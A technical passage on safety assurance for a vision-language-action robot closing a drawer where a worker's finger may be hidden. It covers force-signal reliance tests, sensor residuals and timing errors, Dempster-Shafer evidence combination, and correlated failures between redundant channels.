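| Inserting a USB plug | 60% | 40% | 21.79 N | 34.75 N |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 100% | 100% | 4.59 N | 7.16 N |
| Wiping a vase | 65% | 30% | 3.76 N | 13.24 N |
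| Average | 81.67% | 44.17% | 8.23 N | 22.67 N |

Success rose most where the image is ambiguous. For example, a stack of paper may hold anything from 1 to 50 sheets, and the camera image doesn't show how far down the stamp has to go. Success at stamping fell from 85% to 55% when the controller had only the latest reading instead of the last ten.

Other designs benefit less from the same sensor. *ForceVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns the six readings into one extra item of input, combines it with the processed image and instruction, and uses a small routing network to send each item to one of four specialised subnetworks. In the paper's own tests, this raised average success over five tasks from 37.3% for the baseline model to 60.5%. In the ForceFlow comparison, ForceVLA wiped the whiteboard successfully every time, but with a deviation of 20.16 newtons, almost three times that of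 the ForceFlow version that received no force signal.

Simply appending force readings to the posture data may not improve performance. Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues (2026) tried this with π0 in *ForceVLA2*, a successor to that design, and measured 17% average success over five tasks, compared with 18% without force. *FD-VLA* reports that its robot did worse on average when real force measurements replaced a learned substitute, and attributes this to noise in the raw signal.

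How much force contributes also depends on the job. Chang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame*, studied simulated assembly with two cameras and a wrist sensor. They gave the robot a wrong position for the part it had to fit, with errors that had a standard deviation of up to 5 millimetres along each axis. Removing force lowered success by 12 to 18 percentage points when the robot had to insert a peg with 0.114 millimetres of clearance, and the drop grew with the position error. The drop was 5 to 8 points for a nut and 0 to 1 for a gear. However, the peg results varied by 10 to 15 points between training runs that differed only in their random starting values, which is almost as much as the effect of removing force.

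Small trials on real robots are even harder to interpret. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* that a two-handed robot's average success rate fell from 34% to 23% without force signals. The robot succeeded in 27 of 80 trials with force signals and 18 of 80 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

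The drawer probably combines the difficulties of the tight peg and the gear. When a finger is hidden, force carries information that the cameras lack, as it does with the tight peg. But the training data consist of empty drawers closing smoothly, and a robot can close those well without force signals, as with the gear. Ordinary training would then do little to teach the VLA the response to force that would protect the finger.

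### What each kind of test proves

The studies above use three test designs, and an assurance case should state which one produced its evidence.

To mask a signal, the engineer runs the finished controller on a set of tasks, then replaces one input with an empty value, such as a blank instruction or zeros for force, and runs the same tasks again without changing the controller's weights. If the results change, that controller depends on the input in those tasks. The change doesn't necessarily mean the controller uses the input sensibly, because a network that has never received force readings of zero while the arm is pushing may behave erratically. Unchanged results are also weak evidence that the input has no influence, as the 199 successes in familiar scenes show.

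To retrain without a signal, the engineer trains a second controller on the same demonstrations with that input missing from the start, preferably several times with different random starting values, and compares it with the original. Chang and colleagues chose this design because masking measures how much a trained network depends on an input, while retraining measures what the input contributes. The result helps a designer decide whether a force sensor is worth its cost for a given job. It reveals little about the controller that will work at the bench, because that controller is a different network. The 44.6% in RoboCasa shows that the tasks did not require instructions, but not whether the full model followed them.

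The most useful test design for a safety claim changes the signal so that the correct action changes too. The engineer picks a situation, writes down what the robot should do for each value of the signal, then varies only the signal and observes what the robot does. LIBERO-CF does this with language. Because the correct action is known in advance, the test can show whether the robot responds correctly to the signal, not just whether its behavior changes.

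*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows that a controller can depend on a signal but misinterpret it. Its robots had to grasp one of two objects, so guessing would succeed half the time. The model GR00T-N1.6 was correct in 100% of trials when the instruction named a position, but in only 5% when it named a colour and the researchers had swapped the colours. A score that far below chance means the word did control the arm. In training, the red object had always been at the bottom, so the model had learned to treat "red" as "move down". Masking the instruction would have revealed the model's strong dependence on language, but not this error. Another model, π0.5, often stalled when the colour and the learned direction conflicted.

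A change test can also mislead if it covers too narrow a range. Lee froze the images and posture at moments during the descent, inserted wrist readings from real contacts and measured how much of the commanded descent they cancelled. At forces like those in the demonstrations, the original model responded about as strongly as the altered one, so it would have passed a test limited to those forces. Lee then scaled the inserted readings up from 8 to 12 newtons, the range where the task most needs the arm to slow its descent. The original model's response shrank from 36% of its descent to 28%, while the altered model's grew from 31% to 115%, which means the arm began to retreat.

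The engineer can change the signal at the input, as Lee did, or change the physical situation. Li and colleagues suddenly lowered the base under a bottle just as the arm was about to press it. Their robot adapted and completed the press, while other VLAs failed to keep stable contact. A physical change is realistic, but it can alter the image, the posture and the force together, so it doesn't show which signal the robot responded to. Inserting a reading at the input isolates one signal, but it may create combinations that never occur in reality. Lee used both kinds of test, including a simulation in which the model's own movements determined the next force reading, and did not treat any single test as decisive.

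Even a correct response may come too late. Lee calculates that the arm had to stop within about 2 millimetres of contact, and that a model that gets new readings only every 330 milliseconds could not do this while descending at the demonstrated speed. The altered model succeeded because it had learned to approach slowly, press and retreat, with the force signal then controlling the rest of the motion. With the drawer, the robot also has about 2 millimetres in which to stop before the force on a finger reaches its sustained limit.

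### Task success and harm

An assessor could object that most of these figures, like those from the drawer-opening benchmark, measure task completion and not harm. The whiteboard results support this objection. The ForceFlow robot succeeded every time with or without the force signal, but without the signal its force deviated 56% more from the expert's.

*GIFT* (Sarusi, 2026) provides a clearer example, comparing two models that controlled a robot hand as it grasped and held a plastic cup. One model received force values, and the other was trained with zeros in their place. The hand had no touch sensors, so Sarusi estimated the force from motor currents. Sarusi fixed the number of trials and the measurements in advance. Both models succeeded in all 25 of their trials, but the median grip was 2.55 newtons without force input and 1.20 newtons with it. Judged by success rate alone, the force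 signal would have seemed useless. The controllers without force input also pressed harder in the assembly study, by 8% to 11%.

So the force signal can change how hard a robot pushes even when it does not change whether the robot succeeds. These measurements are still not enough to judge the risk of injury. The ForceFlow deviation is the same for a press 10 newtons too soft as for one 10 newtons too hard, so an average of 22.67 newtons does not mean the robot pushed that much too hard. Sarusi measured the steady grip, and the force estimate saturated near 5 newtons, too low to capture the peak at first contact, which may be what injures a finger in a drawer.

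### A reliance test for the drawer

A test for the bench should therefore use the peak force on a dummy finger as its outcome. The engineer sets up the dummy, its gauge and a loaded drawer as before, and starts each run with "close the drawer". A small program between the wrist sensor and the VLA can replace the true readings with recorded ones. It must not sit between the sensor and the safety function, which needs the true readings throughout. Four kinds of run, in random order, are enough for a start:

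| In the gap | Readings the VLA receives | Right behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | True | Drawer closes |
| Dummy finger | True | Arm stops and releases the pressure |
| Dummy finger | Recorded with an empty gap | None possible from force alone |
| Nothing | Recorded with the dummy finger | Arm stops |

The engineer should match the recordings to the drawer's position rather than to elapsed time, so that every reading the VLA receives is plausible for where the arm is. Because no one is near the machine, the engineer can also raise the safety function's force limit for these runs, perhaps to 200 newtons if the gauge and drawer can withstand it. At the normal limit, the safety function would stop every bad run at about the same force, and the engineer would not learn how hard the VLA would have pushed.

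The key comparison is between dummy-finger runs with true force readings and those with recorded ones. If the median peak force is 60 newtons with true readings and 200 with recorded ones, the VLA uses force to protect the finger, at least under these conditions. If the median peak is 200 newtons in both, the signal reaches the VLA but doesn't help protect the finger. If it is 60 in both, something else is limiting the force, such as a speed cap or an arm that yields under load, and the assurance case should rest on that instead. The engineer should also record the force a few seconds after the arm stops, to check that the arm has reached a safe state.

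The dummy must actually be invisible to the cameras. Even a gauge cable hanging out of the drawer could let the VLA tell runs with the dummy from runs without it. To check, the engineer can feed the VLA images from both kinds of run, keep all other inputs identical and see whether its commands differ by more than they do between repeats with the same image.

Lee's results are a reason to vary the test conditions. The runs should include stiffer dummies, faster closing and heavier loads than the demonstrations contained, because a response that works at the demonstrated forces may weaken at higher ones. They should also include a drawer that sticks with nothing in the gap. A VLA that stops whenever it meets resistance would protect the finger, but the workers might soon look for a way to bypass it.

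The engineer should test spoken remarks in separate runs. With the dummy in place and true force readings, the engineer can compare runs in which the colleague says nothing with runs in which the colleague says "it sticks, push harder". If the remark raises the peak force, the colleague's guess is influencing the VLA despite the sensor readings, and only the safety function would protect a real finger. "Wait, my finger is in there" should stop the arm before contact, even if the gap is empty. The engineer should also try wordings that are absent from the training data and negated instructions such as "don't push", because a model that has learned to associate "push" with a movement may push anyway.

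These comparisons show whether a signal has an effect. Showing that the force stays under the limit takes more runs, all with the normal safety settings. If 200 independent closings on the dummy produce no peak above the limit, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate of such peaks is below about 1.5% under the tested conditions. That is weak assurance for a drawer that closes hundreds of times a day, and whether it is enough depends on how often a finger is in the gap.

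## Agreement and contradiction between signals

A VLA that uses every signal can still go wrong if the signals all fit the same false explanation, as they do at the bench. Someone reading the log could easily count the image, the force reading and the colleague's remark as three pieces of evidence that the drawer is just stuck.

An image, a sentence and a force reading have no common unit, so comparing them requires a model that predicts one from another. Two signals agree if a stated model, given one signal and the planned movement, predicts the other to within the model's usual error, and they contradict each other if the error is much larger than usual. A claim that "vision and force agree" is therefore incomplete until the engineer states the model and its usual error.

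### Checking a force reading against an image

The engineer first has to find out which readings belong to the same moment. *Tacinf* (2026), a system for recording touch and video, stamps every reading with the clock of one computer. The timestamps are then comparable, but readings with the same timestamp may have been taken at different moments because each sensor has its own delay. *ViTaMIn-B* (2025) measures a camera's delay by filming a changing marker on a screen and comparing the time the marker was displayed with the time its image arrived. In *Hoi!* (2025), a collection of recordings of people operating real drawers and doors, Engelbracht, Zurbrügg and colleagues used a similar method with a code that changed 25 times a second, and aligned their devices to within about 10 to 25 milliseconds. Software cannot fully correct for a delay that varies from one reading to the next, so Gao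 and colleagues recommend a shared hardware trigger when contact changes quickly.

Because the sensors run at different rates, the program also has to fill in values between readings. *VTouch++* (2026), another data collection, draws a straight line between neighbouring readings or repeats the last value. Repeated values can mislead because a frozen sensor looks exactly like steady contact. *ACTS* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model that predicts touch and video, addresses this by flagging every repeated touch image.

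Next come the coordinate frames. The wrist sensor measures along its own axes, which turn with the wrist, while the drawer slides along its runners. The force along the runners is

F = u · R(f − w)

where f is the force reading, w is the weight of the robot's hand along the sensor's axes, R rotates the result into the axes of the room, and u is a vector of length 1 pointing along the runners. Positions need the same care. Ma and colleagues compared a robot's movements as calculated from its joint angles with movements measured by external cameras. Per time step, the two differed by a median of 0.33 millimetres, about half the median movement. Play in the joints and bending of the arm under load are likely causes, and joint angles reveal neither. Against a finger with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, 0.33 millimetres makes a difference of about 25 newtons.

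Now the program can make its prediction. Suppose the image shows the drawer 20 millimetres from closed with nothing visible in the way, and the plan is to keep pushing at 10 millimetres a second. In earlier closings, the push at this point took 5 newtons, and the predictions were off by a typical spread (one standard deviation) of 1.5 newtons. The sensor reads 14 newtons. The difference between the measured and predicted values is the residual:

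residual = 14 − 5 = 9 newtons

9 / 1.5 = 6 spreads

If the errors follow a bell curve, a residual this large occurs by chance about twice in a billion readings. Real errors often include more outliers than a bell curve predicts. Whatever the distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most 1 in 36 residuals is this large. The engineer should therefore count how often large residuals occur in recorded closings.

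The alarm threshold matters because frequent readings create many chances for a false alarm. At 120 readings a second with independent, normally distributed errors, a threshold of three standard deviations would cause a false alarm about every three seconds, and a threshold of six would cause one about every seven weeks. The higher threshold would still reduce the force on a trapped finger. At 10 millimetres a second, the force would reach that threshold, 9 newtons, within about 12 milliseconds of contact. If the arm then took 100 milliseconds to react, it would stop with about 86 newtons on the finger, compared with 107 for the fixed threshold of 30 newtons above friction.

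All of this depends on the 1.5 newtons being right. Engelbracht and colleagues tested ForceSight, an existing model that predicts the necessary force from an image with depth information and a goal such as "open the drawer". Its typical error was 0.40 newtons on its developers' data but 2.57 newtons on the new recordings, and 3.69 in an office with magnetic drawers. An engineer who took the spread from the original data would have seen typical errors more than six times that spread even when nothing was wrong. Counting only the force along the direction of movement reduced the average error to 2.23 newtons, so part of the error came from how people held the tool while recording. The engineer at the bench should measure the spread on the kinds of drawers, loads and speeds in the operating domain.

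A simpler test compares a signal only with its own recent past. *VTouch++* flags readings that are too far from a moving average, relative to the signal's spread. This catches sudden jumps but can miss a slow rise in force, because the average rises with it. Because the test uses no second signal, a normal result does not mean that force and vision agree.

A residual of six spreads shows that something in the chain is wrong, but doesn't identify the cause. A finger may be in the gap, the runner may have swollen, the sensor may have drifted, or the prediction may assume an empty drawer when the drawer is full of tools.

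### How a clock error imitates a finger

The clocks are another suspect. Suppose the drawer closes at 250 millimetres a second and the program stamps each image when it arrives, 100 milliseconds after the camera took it. In that time the drawer moves

250 mm/s × 0.1 s = 25 mm

so the program places the drawer front 25 millimetres farther from closed than it really is. When the drawer reaches its frame, the program still predicts 5 newtons of ordinary sliding, and the sensor registers the impact. The result is a large residual even though both sensors work and nobody's finger is in the gap.

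An error in the other direction is more dangerous. If the program corrects for a delay that the camera no longer has, it estimates that the drawer is 25 millimetres further in than it is. When a finger stops the drawer 20 millimetres short of closed, the program calculates that the drawer has reached the frame, so it treats strong resistance as normal and finds no contradiction. The position error disappears once the drawer has stood still for a tenth of a second, but at 250 millimetres a second the force on the finger passes 140 newtons in about 7 milliseconds.

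Errors of this size are easy to overlook. *FELT* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating touch images from camera images, discarded recordings in which the matched image and touch reading were more than 100 milliseconds apart. That may be strict enough for training data, but for a check on a fast drawer it would allow the full 25-millimetre error. For the microscope robot in *Learning From a Steady Hand* (2026), a poor match between camera and arm could have come from the timestamps or from a wrong estimate of the camera's position. On one of the two microscopes, most of the mismatch came from the timestamps.

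A mistimed prediction can make a robot perform worse than no prediction. *Reliability-Aware Future Conditioning for Temporally Robust Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that receives a generated video of how its task should continue. The robot succeeded in 54.0% of trials without the video, 69.8% with a correctly timed video, and 34.2% with the same video shifted by five frames.

Slowing the drawer reduces the position error in proportion. At 10 millimetres a second, a timing error of 100 milliseconds puts the drawer's measured position off by only 1 millimetre, and the 10 to 25 milliseconds that Engelbracht and colleagues achieved would put it off by at most a quarter of a millimetre. The speed cap for the last stretch therefore makes the check more reliable, as well as giving the arm time to stop.

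### Several residuals at once

Small deviations in several signals can add up to strong evidence. Suppose the wrist force, the motor current and the drawer's position each differ from their predictions by 2.2 spreads. None of them would set off an alarm at three spreads. If the errors are independent, the engineer can square the deviations and add them:

D² = 2.2² + 2.2² + 2.2² = 14.5

When nothing is wrong and the errors are normally distributed, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution. For three signals, it then exceeds 11.34 only 1% of the time, so the three deviations together are suspicious.

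Usually the errors are not independent. A slightly rougher runner raises both the wrist force and the motor current, so the two tend to be off together. The general formula allows for this:

D² = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

Here r is the list of residuals, and S is their covariance matrix, a table of how widely each residual varies and how strongly each pair varies together. With only the force and the current, both 2.2 spreads too high, D² would be 9.7 if they were independent, above the 1% threshold of 9.21 for two signals. With a correlation of 0.9, D² would be only 5.1, because a rough runner would explain both deviations. If one were 2.2 spreads too high and the other 2.2 too low, D² would be 97 at the same correlation, because signals that normally rise and fall together would have deviated in opposite directions.

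Adding signals can also weaken the test. A force residual of 3.5 spreads contributes 12.25 to the total, which is above the single-signal threshold of 6.63. If the engineer adds nine independent, normal signals, each contributes about 1, so the total is about 21. The threshold for ten signals is 23.21, so the alarm does not go off. A sensor therefore needs its own test if it is the only one that can detect a particular danger.

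Even a clear contradiction does not identify the faulty signal. Lee, Tan and colleagues (*Detect, Reject, Correct*, 2020) tried to find it automatically for a simulated robot inserting a peg into a hole. Their network compressed images, depth and force into a single list of numbers, reconstructed each signal from that list and compared it with the original. If several signals looked wrong, the program discarded the one with the most unusual error. When the images were corrupted, this method raised the robot's success rate from 29.3% to 80.7%.

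At the drawer, the same procedure could discard the force sensor, which is the only one that responds to the finger. The image looks normal, so the force reading is the odd one out, even though it is correct. Lee and colleagues tested the method mostly on crude faults, such as black boxes in the image and forces set to zero. They also capped extreme force readings, because pushing with 100 newtons instead of 30 made little difference for their peg, though it makes a great deal of difference for a finger.

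### Turning a sentence into a prediction

To check the remark "it sticks", the engineer has to work out what the force sensor should show if the remark is true, because a remark has no numerical reading from which to subtract a prediction. If friction is holding the drawer, the drawer should resist being pushed but not spring back when the pushing stops. A trapped finger behaves more like a spring, so its resistance grows as the drawer compresses it, and it pushes the drawer back when the pressure is released.

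The safest way to tell a trapped finger from friction is to back the arm off. Suppose the arm is pushing with 30 newtons, of which friction takes up 5 and the other 25 compress a finger by a third of a millimetre. As the arm retreats, the finger pushes the drawer back about 0.27 millimetres, until the finger's force only matches the friction. A drawer held by friction alone would stay where it was. The 0.27-millimetre movement is smaller than the 0.33-millimetre disagreement that Ma and colleagues found between two ways of measuring a robot's movement, so the engineer would need a more precise position sensor on the drawer or would have to rely on how gradually the force falls.

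The force may fall gradually in both cases, however, because the arm bends under load. If the arm has a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre, pushing against an immovable drawer raises the force by 50 newtons for each millimetre of commanded movement. With a finger in the gap, the arm and finger act as springs in series, and the force rises by 30 newtons per millimetre. The resistance is softer than that of a firmly stuck drawer, but a program that checked only for springy resistance would find it in both cases.

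The word "sticks" is ambiguous too, because people also use it when a sponge or crumpled glove is caught behind a drawer. Either would push back much as a finger does, so the remark gives the program no clear prediction to test. The same resistance can also indicate success or failure, depending on what came before. *CoTacWAM* (2026), a robot model that uses vision and touch, gives the example of a plug, which meets substantial resistance both when fully inserted and when pressing against the front of the socket. Its program therefore examines the recent history of force and movement before it reports a failure.

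"Push harder" is even more difficult to test because a command is neither true nor false, so no residual can refute it. It does presuppose that more force will close the drawer, but testing that would mean squeezing whatever is in the gap. An engineer should have the robot back off slightly to check the diagnosis "it sticks", and should not count the command as evidence about the drawer.

### Why agreement may prove nothing

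Even if a remark passes its check, it supports the friction explanation only to the extent that a finger would have produced something different. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

odds of a finger after the signals = odds before × p(signals | finger) / p(signals | sticking)

Suppose that a finger causes 1 in 100 of the stalls that happen at this point. Neither the camera nor the colleague can see into the gap, so the image and the remark are each as likely with a finger as without one. Both likelihood ratios are therefore 1, and the probability of a finger stays at 1 in 100. Suppose also that the retreat test gives a finger-like result in 90% of cases with a finger and 10% of cases without. If it then gives that result, the odds of a finger rise ninefold and the probability reaches about 8%.

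Signals can also agree because one was calculated from another. In *FD-VLA*, a network computes a substitute for force readings from the camera images and the readings of the robot's own state. The network was trained to produce output resembling an encoded version of the real force sensor's readings. In operation, the model uses the cameras and state sensors but not the force sensor. Over three tasks with 30 trials each, the robot succeeded 61.1% of the time with the substitute, compared with 38.9% for the same base model with raw force readings and 23.3% without any force input.

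The predicted force is still not independent evidence, because it is calculated from the images and the robot's state. A finger hidden behind the gripper and a swollen runner could produce the same inputs, and therefore the same predicted force. Under the data processing inequality from information theory, the prediction cannot contain more information about the finger than those inputs do. If the robot's state includes measured motor torques, they provide some physical evidence of contact, and an assurance case could cite them directly, but it could not cite the predicted force as a separate measurement.

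*FELT* raises the same issue with touch. It adds features learned from touch recordings to a robot that has only a camera in operation, which raised success by 15 to 22.5 percentage points on four tasks. On two of them, the robot did slightly better than one with real touch sensors, though with 40 trials per task that could be chance. The real sensors were still better for estimating how hard the fingers were pressing. Li and colleagues state that contact properties that leave no visible trace cannot be recovered from the image, and that the method can fail when the view is heavily blocked.

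*DexTacWAM* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complicated case, in which a two-handed robot has a touch sensor in each fingertip. The network learns to predict the robot's movements and six force values for each of the robot's ten fingers. In operation, it receives images of how the soft surface of each fingertip deforms, but no force input. These images are real evidence of contact and can contradict the cameras. The force values in the output are predictions, but an assessor who found them in a log could easily mistake them for measurements. Even fingertip sensors would have limited value at the bench, because the gripper touches the front of the drawer and the worker's finger is on the other side.

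Two signals in a log sometimes come from the same measurement. Ma and colleagues estimate force from touch images, with an average error of 0.318 newtons in calibration tests. If the sensor's soft surface tears, both the image and the force estimate may be wrong in matching ways. In *CONTACT*, a study of robots that take things apart, Saka, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave their robot a touch image and a force map computed from the same sensor. Simply joining the two worked less well than using either alone.

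To find such links, the engineer can trace every logged signal back to the physical device that produced it, then confirm the result by pressing on the wrist sensor while keeping the images and posture fixed. If a logged "force" value does not change, it is not measuring force. Two sensors that pass this test are not necessarily independent, because separate devices can still fail for a common reason.

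### Combining evidence that conflicts

Robots often have to combine several signals into a single estimate, and the calculation can hide a contradiction. A common method is to average the values, giving more weight to those with a smaller spread. In the example with 5 and 14 newtons, suppose the prediction and the sensor each have a spread of 1.06 newtons, which gives their difference the spread of 1.5. The combined estimate is then 9.5 newtons with a spread of 0.75. It appears more precise than either input, although it is more than four input spreads away from both. The formula for the combined spread does not include the disagreement, so the engineer has to check the residual before averaging.

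Dempster's rule, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster, tries to account for conflict explicitly. Each source distributes a total belief of 1 among the possible answers, and may also assign some of it to a group of answers, such as "free space or a cushion", if it cannot tell them apart. The rule multiplies every belief from one source by every belief from the other and assigns each product to whatever answers the two have in common. Products with nothing in common make up the conflict K. The rule discards them and scales up the rest:

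m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is exactly A] / (1 − K)

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found a case in which this goes badly wrong. Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, explained the theory in terms of database searches, and his well-known counterexample is about two doctors who disagree on a diagnosis. The same numbers can describe the drawer. From the image, a program assigns 0.99 to free space in the gap and 0.01 to a cushion. From the force reading, another program assigns 0.99 to a rigid object and 0.01 to a cushion. The products are:

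| | Force: rigid object (0.99) | Force: cushion (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Image: free space (0.99) | 0.9801, conflict | 0.0099, conflict |
| Image: cushion (0.01) | 0.0099, conflict | 0.0001, cushion |

K is 0.9999, so the rule divides the remaining 0.0001 by 0.0001 and gives a cushion as the certain answer, although both programs rated it very unlikely. Other values give the same result, such as 0.6 and 0.4 in place of 0.99 and 0.01. But if either program assigns zero to the cushion, K becomes 1 and the rule requires a division by zero.

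Defenders of the rule can reply that the conclusion follows from the inputs. The image program assigned zero to a rigid object and the force program assigned zero to free space, so if both are completely reliable, only the cushion is left. Multiplying the two sets of numbers and rescaling, as in ordinary probability, gives the same answer. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) notes that Dempster's rule assumes independent and equally reliable sources. On this view, the mistake is treating a camera with a blocked view as completely reliable.

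One remedy is to discount each source before combining them. If the engineer trusts each program only 99% and assigns the other 1% to "don't know", the result changes completely to 49% for free space, 49% for a rigid object, 1.5% for a cushion and 0.5% for "don't know". Another remedy is to check K first and reject the result if K is too high. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that no theory determines in advance when to trust the result, and that discounting cannot solve every such problem. The objection is fair, but the engineer can use test results as well as theory. Tests with the dummy finger can show how often the image program misses a finger behind the gripper, and the engineer can set the discount from that rate.

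A third reply, from the researcher Rolf Haenni, is to stop assuming that the answers exclude each other, since a patient can have two diseases. *DSmT*, a paper in favour of a rival theory, objects that this changes Zadeh's problem instead of solving it. Haenni's reply works well for the drawer, though, because the conflict arose only from the engineer using one list of answers for two different places. The image shows free space in the part of the gap that the camera can see, and the force reading shows something solid somewhere behind the drawer front. Both are true when a finger is hidden from the camera.

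Other rules keep the conflict in the result. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares several of them on Zadeh's example. With the drawer's numbers, they give:

| Rule | Belief in a cushion | Where the rest goes |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 1 | Nothing left |
| Smets | 0.0001 | 0.9999 to "none of the listed answers" |
| Yager | 0.0001 | 0.9999 to "any of the three" |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.0001 | 0.9801 to "free space or rigid object", 0.0198 to pairs that include the cushion |

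Dubois and Prade's rule gives the most useful result here, because it identifies the two explanations that still need to be told apart. The result leaves both possible, so a robot that treated "free space or rigid object" as free space would lose that benefit. Researchers are still debating these rules, and *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) used Zadeh's case to test a new one.

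However, a check for conflict does not detect when signals agree only because they share a source. Suppose the gripper covers the finger in the image, so the image program wrongly assigns 0.8 to an empty gap and 0.2 to "don't know". A force estimate calculated from the same image assigns the same values. Dempster's rule gives zero conflict and raises the belief in an empty gap to 0.96. A third signal with the same values from that image raises it to 0.992.

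## Failures that strike several signals at once

Signals from separate devices can still fail together, and the case for using several of them depends on how often that happens. The usual argument assumes that each channel, meaning a signal together with everything that turns it into a protective action, fails rarely and independently of the others. Harm then requires several rare failures in the same closing, so the engineer multiplies the failure rates and gets a very small number.

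This example uses invented numbers for the drawer. When a finger is in the gap, the vision channel misses it in one of every 1,000 closings. The force layer, made up of the wrist sensor and the safety function that stops the arm, fails to keep the force under its limit in one of every 1,000 of these closings. If the failures are independent, both happen in one such closing in a million.

Now suppose that the robot closes the drawer slowly when the camera shows a hand nearby and at full speed otherwise. A visual miss then leaves the drawer at full speed, which gives the force layer much less time to stop the arm. If it fails in one of every 20 such closings, the joint rate is

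1/1,000 × 1/20 = 1/20,000

or 50 times the first estimate. Even one in 20 is generous. With a reaction time of 100 milliseconds, an arm closing the drawer at 100 millimetres a second would pass the force limit nearly every time. The joint rate would then approach one in 1,000, as if the robot had no force layer.

Testing the two channels separately would not reveal the problem. In a million closings with a finger in the way, vision misses the finger 1,000 times, and the force layer can also fail 1,000 times. Separate tests would give these same two failure rates whether both channels fail together once or 50 times.

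### From correlation to a joint failure rate

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated how much such a link matters. For each closing, write 1 if a channel fails and 0 if it works. If two channels each fail with probability p, the correlation between their failures is

ρ = (p_joint − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

The top of the fraction is the excess of joint failures over what independence predicts. The bottom is the largest excess possible, which occurs when the channels always fail in the same closings. So ρ is 0 for independent failures and 1 for channels that always fail together. When p is small, 1 − p is nearly 1, and rearranging gives

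p_joint ≈ ρp + p²

For two channels that each fail once in 1,000 closings, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 |

The full-speed link at the drawer corresponds to a correlation of only 0.049. It accounts for 49 of every 50 joint failures because p², the joint failure rate for independent channels, is so small. Researchers in many fields would ignore so weak a correlation. Once ρ is larger than p, most joint failures come from the correlation, so more reliable channels need a lower correlation to keep their joint failure rate close to p². Two channels that each fail once in 10,000 closings would need a correlation of about 0.0001 or less.

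The two channels' failures can be correlated even if neither channel influences the other. Suppose that neither channel ever fails at normal supply voltage, but that the voltage is low in one closing out of 100, and each channel then fails one time in 10, independently of the other. Each channel's overall failure rate is one in 1,000, and the joint rate is 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying the overall rates.

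### Experiments with neural networks

Engineers often hope to get independence by building two perception programs differently. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this by training pairs of small neural networks to classify images, either handwritten letters or small colour photographs of animals and machines. They varied whether the two networks had the same training images, the same design and the same method of setting their starting weights, and then measured the correlation between their errors:

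| | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same training images | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Separate training images | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation somewhat. Changing the design or the starting weights had almost no effect. When the networks differed in all three, each misread about 10% of the letters. If their errors had been independent, both would have misread about 1.1% of the letters, but at the measured correlation both would misread about 6.5%.

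The two networks' errors coincided most when the networks were most certain. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by the networks' combined uncertainty. With everything separate, the correlation between errors on letters was 0.27 in the most uncertain group and rounded to 1.0 in the two most certain groups. When both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too. An assessor should therefore not be much reassured when two image programs both report an empty gap with high confidence.

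The researchers also tried to train the networks to make different errors by adding a penalty when one network repeated the other's mistake. A mild penalty lowered the correlation between their errors to around 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A penalty strong enough to push the correlation below 0.3 cut the networks' average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%, too large a loss for the lower correlation to be worthwhile for safety.

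Different viewpoints helped more. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was 0.24 without any penalty. At least one of the five was right for 97% of the digits. With the same individual accuracies but independent errors, that figure would have been 99.9%, so all five were wrong roughly 30 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The comparison with the letters is only rough, because these networks were much less accurate to begin with.

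Gottschalk and colleagues caution that these results do not carry over directly to physically different sensors such as cameras and radar. A camera and a wrist force sensor probably share fewer errors than two programs that classify the same picture. But the full-speed link comes from how the robot uses the sensors, so it would exist even if both worked perfectly. The experiments are good evidence that engineers can't assume errors are independent, but only weak evidence of how strongly they are correlated at the drawer.

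### What it takes to prove independence

The number of test closings follows from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability p, it gets through N independent closings without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, this probability must be at most 0.05, so N has to be at least about 3/p. The times in the table assume that a test rig runs day and night and needs 10 seconds to close the drawer on the dummy finger and reset:

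| Claim | Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free closings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 hours |
| Both channels, with the full-speed link | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 7 days |
| Both channels, independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 11 months |

These are minimum counts. A channel with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 closings would pass the first test only one time in 20, while one that fails a tenth as often would pass about three times in four. The calculation also assumes that the closings are independent, so 3,000 closings with the dummy in the same position under the same lamp provide much weaker evidence than 3,000 under varied conditions.

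An engineer may not extend the test after a failure until the numbers look better. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that an extension gives a system that is worse than the target another chance to pass by luck. The engineer has to fix the drawer robot and start a new test, unless the test was planned from the outset with a statistical method that allows for continued testing.

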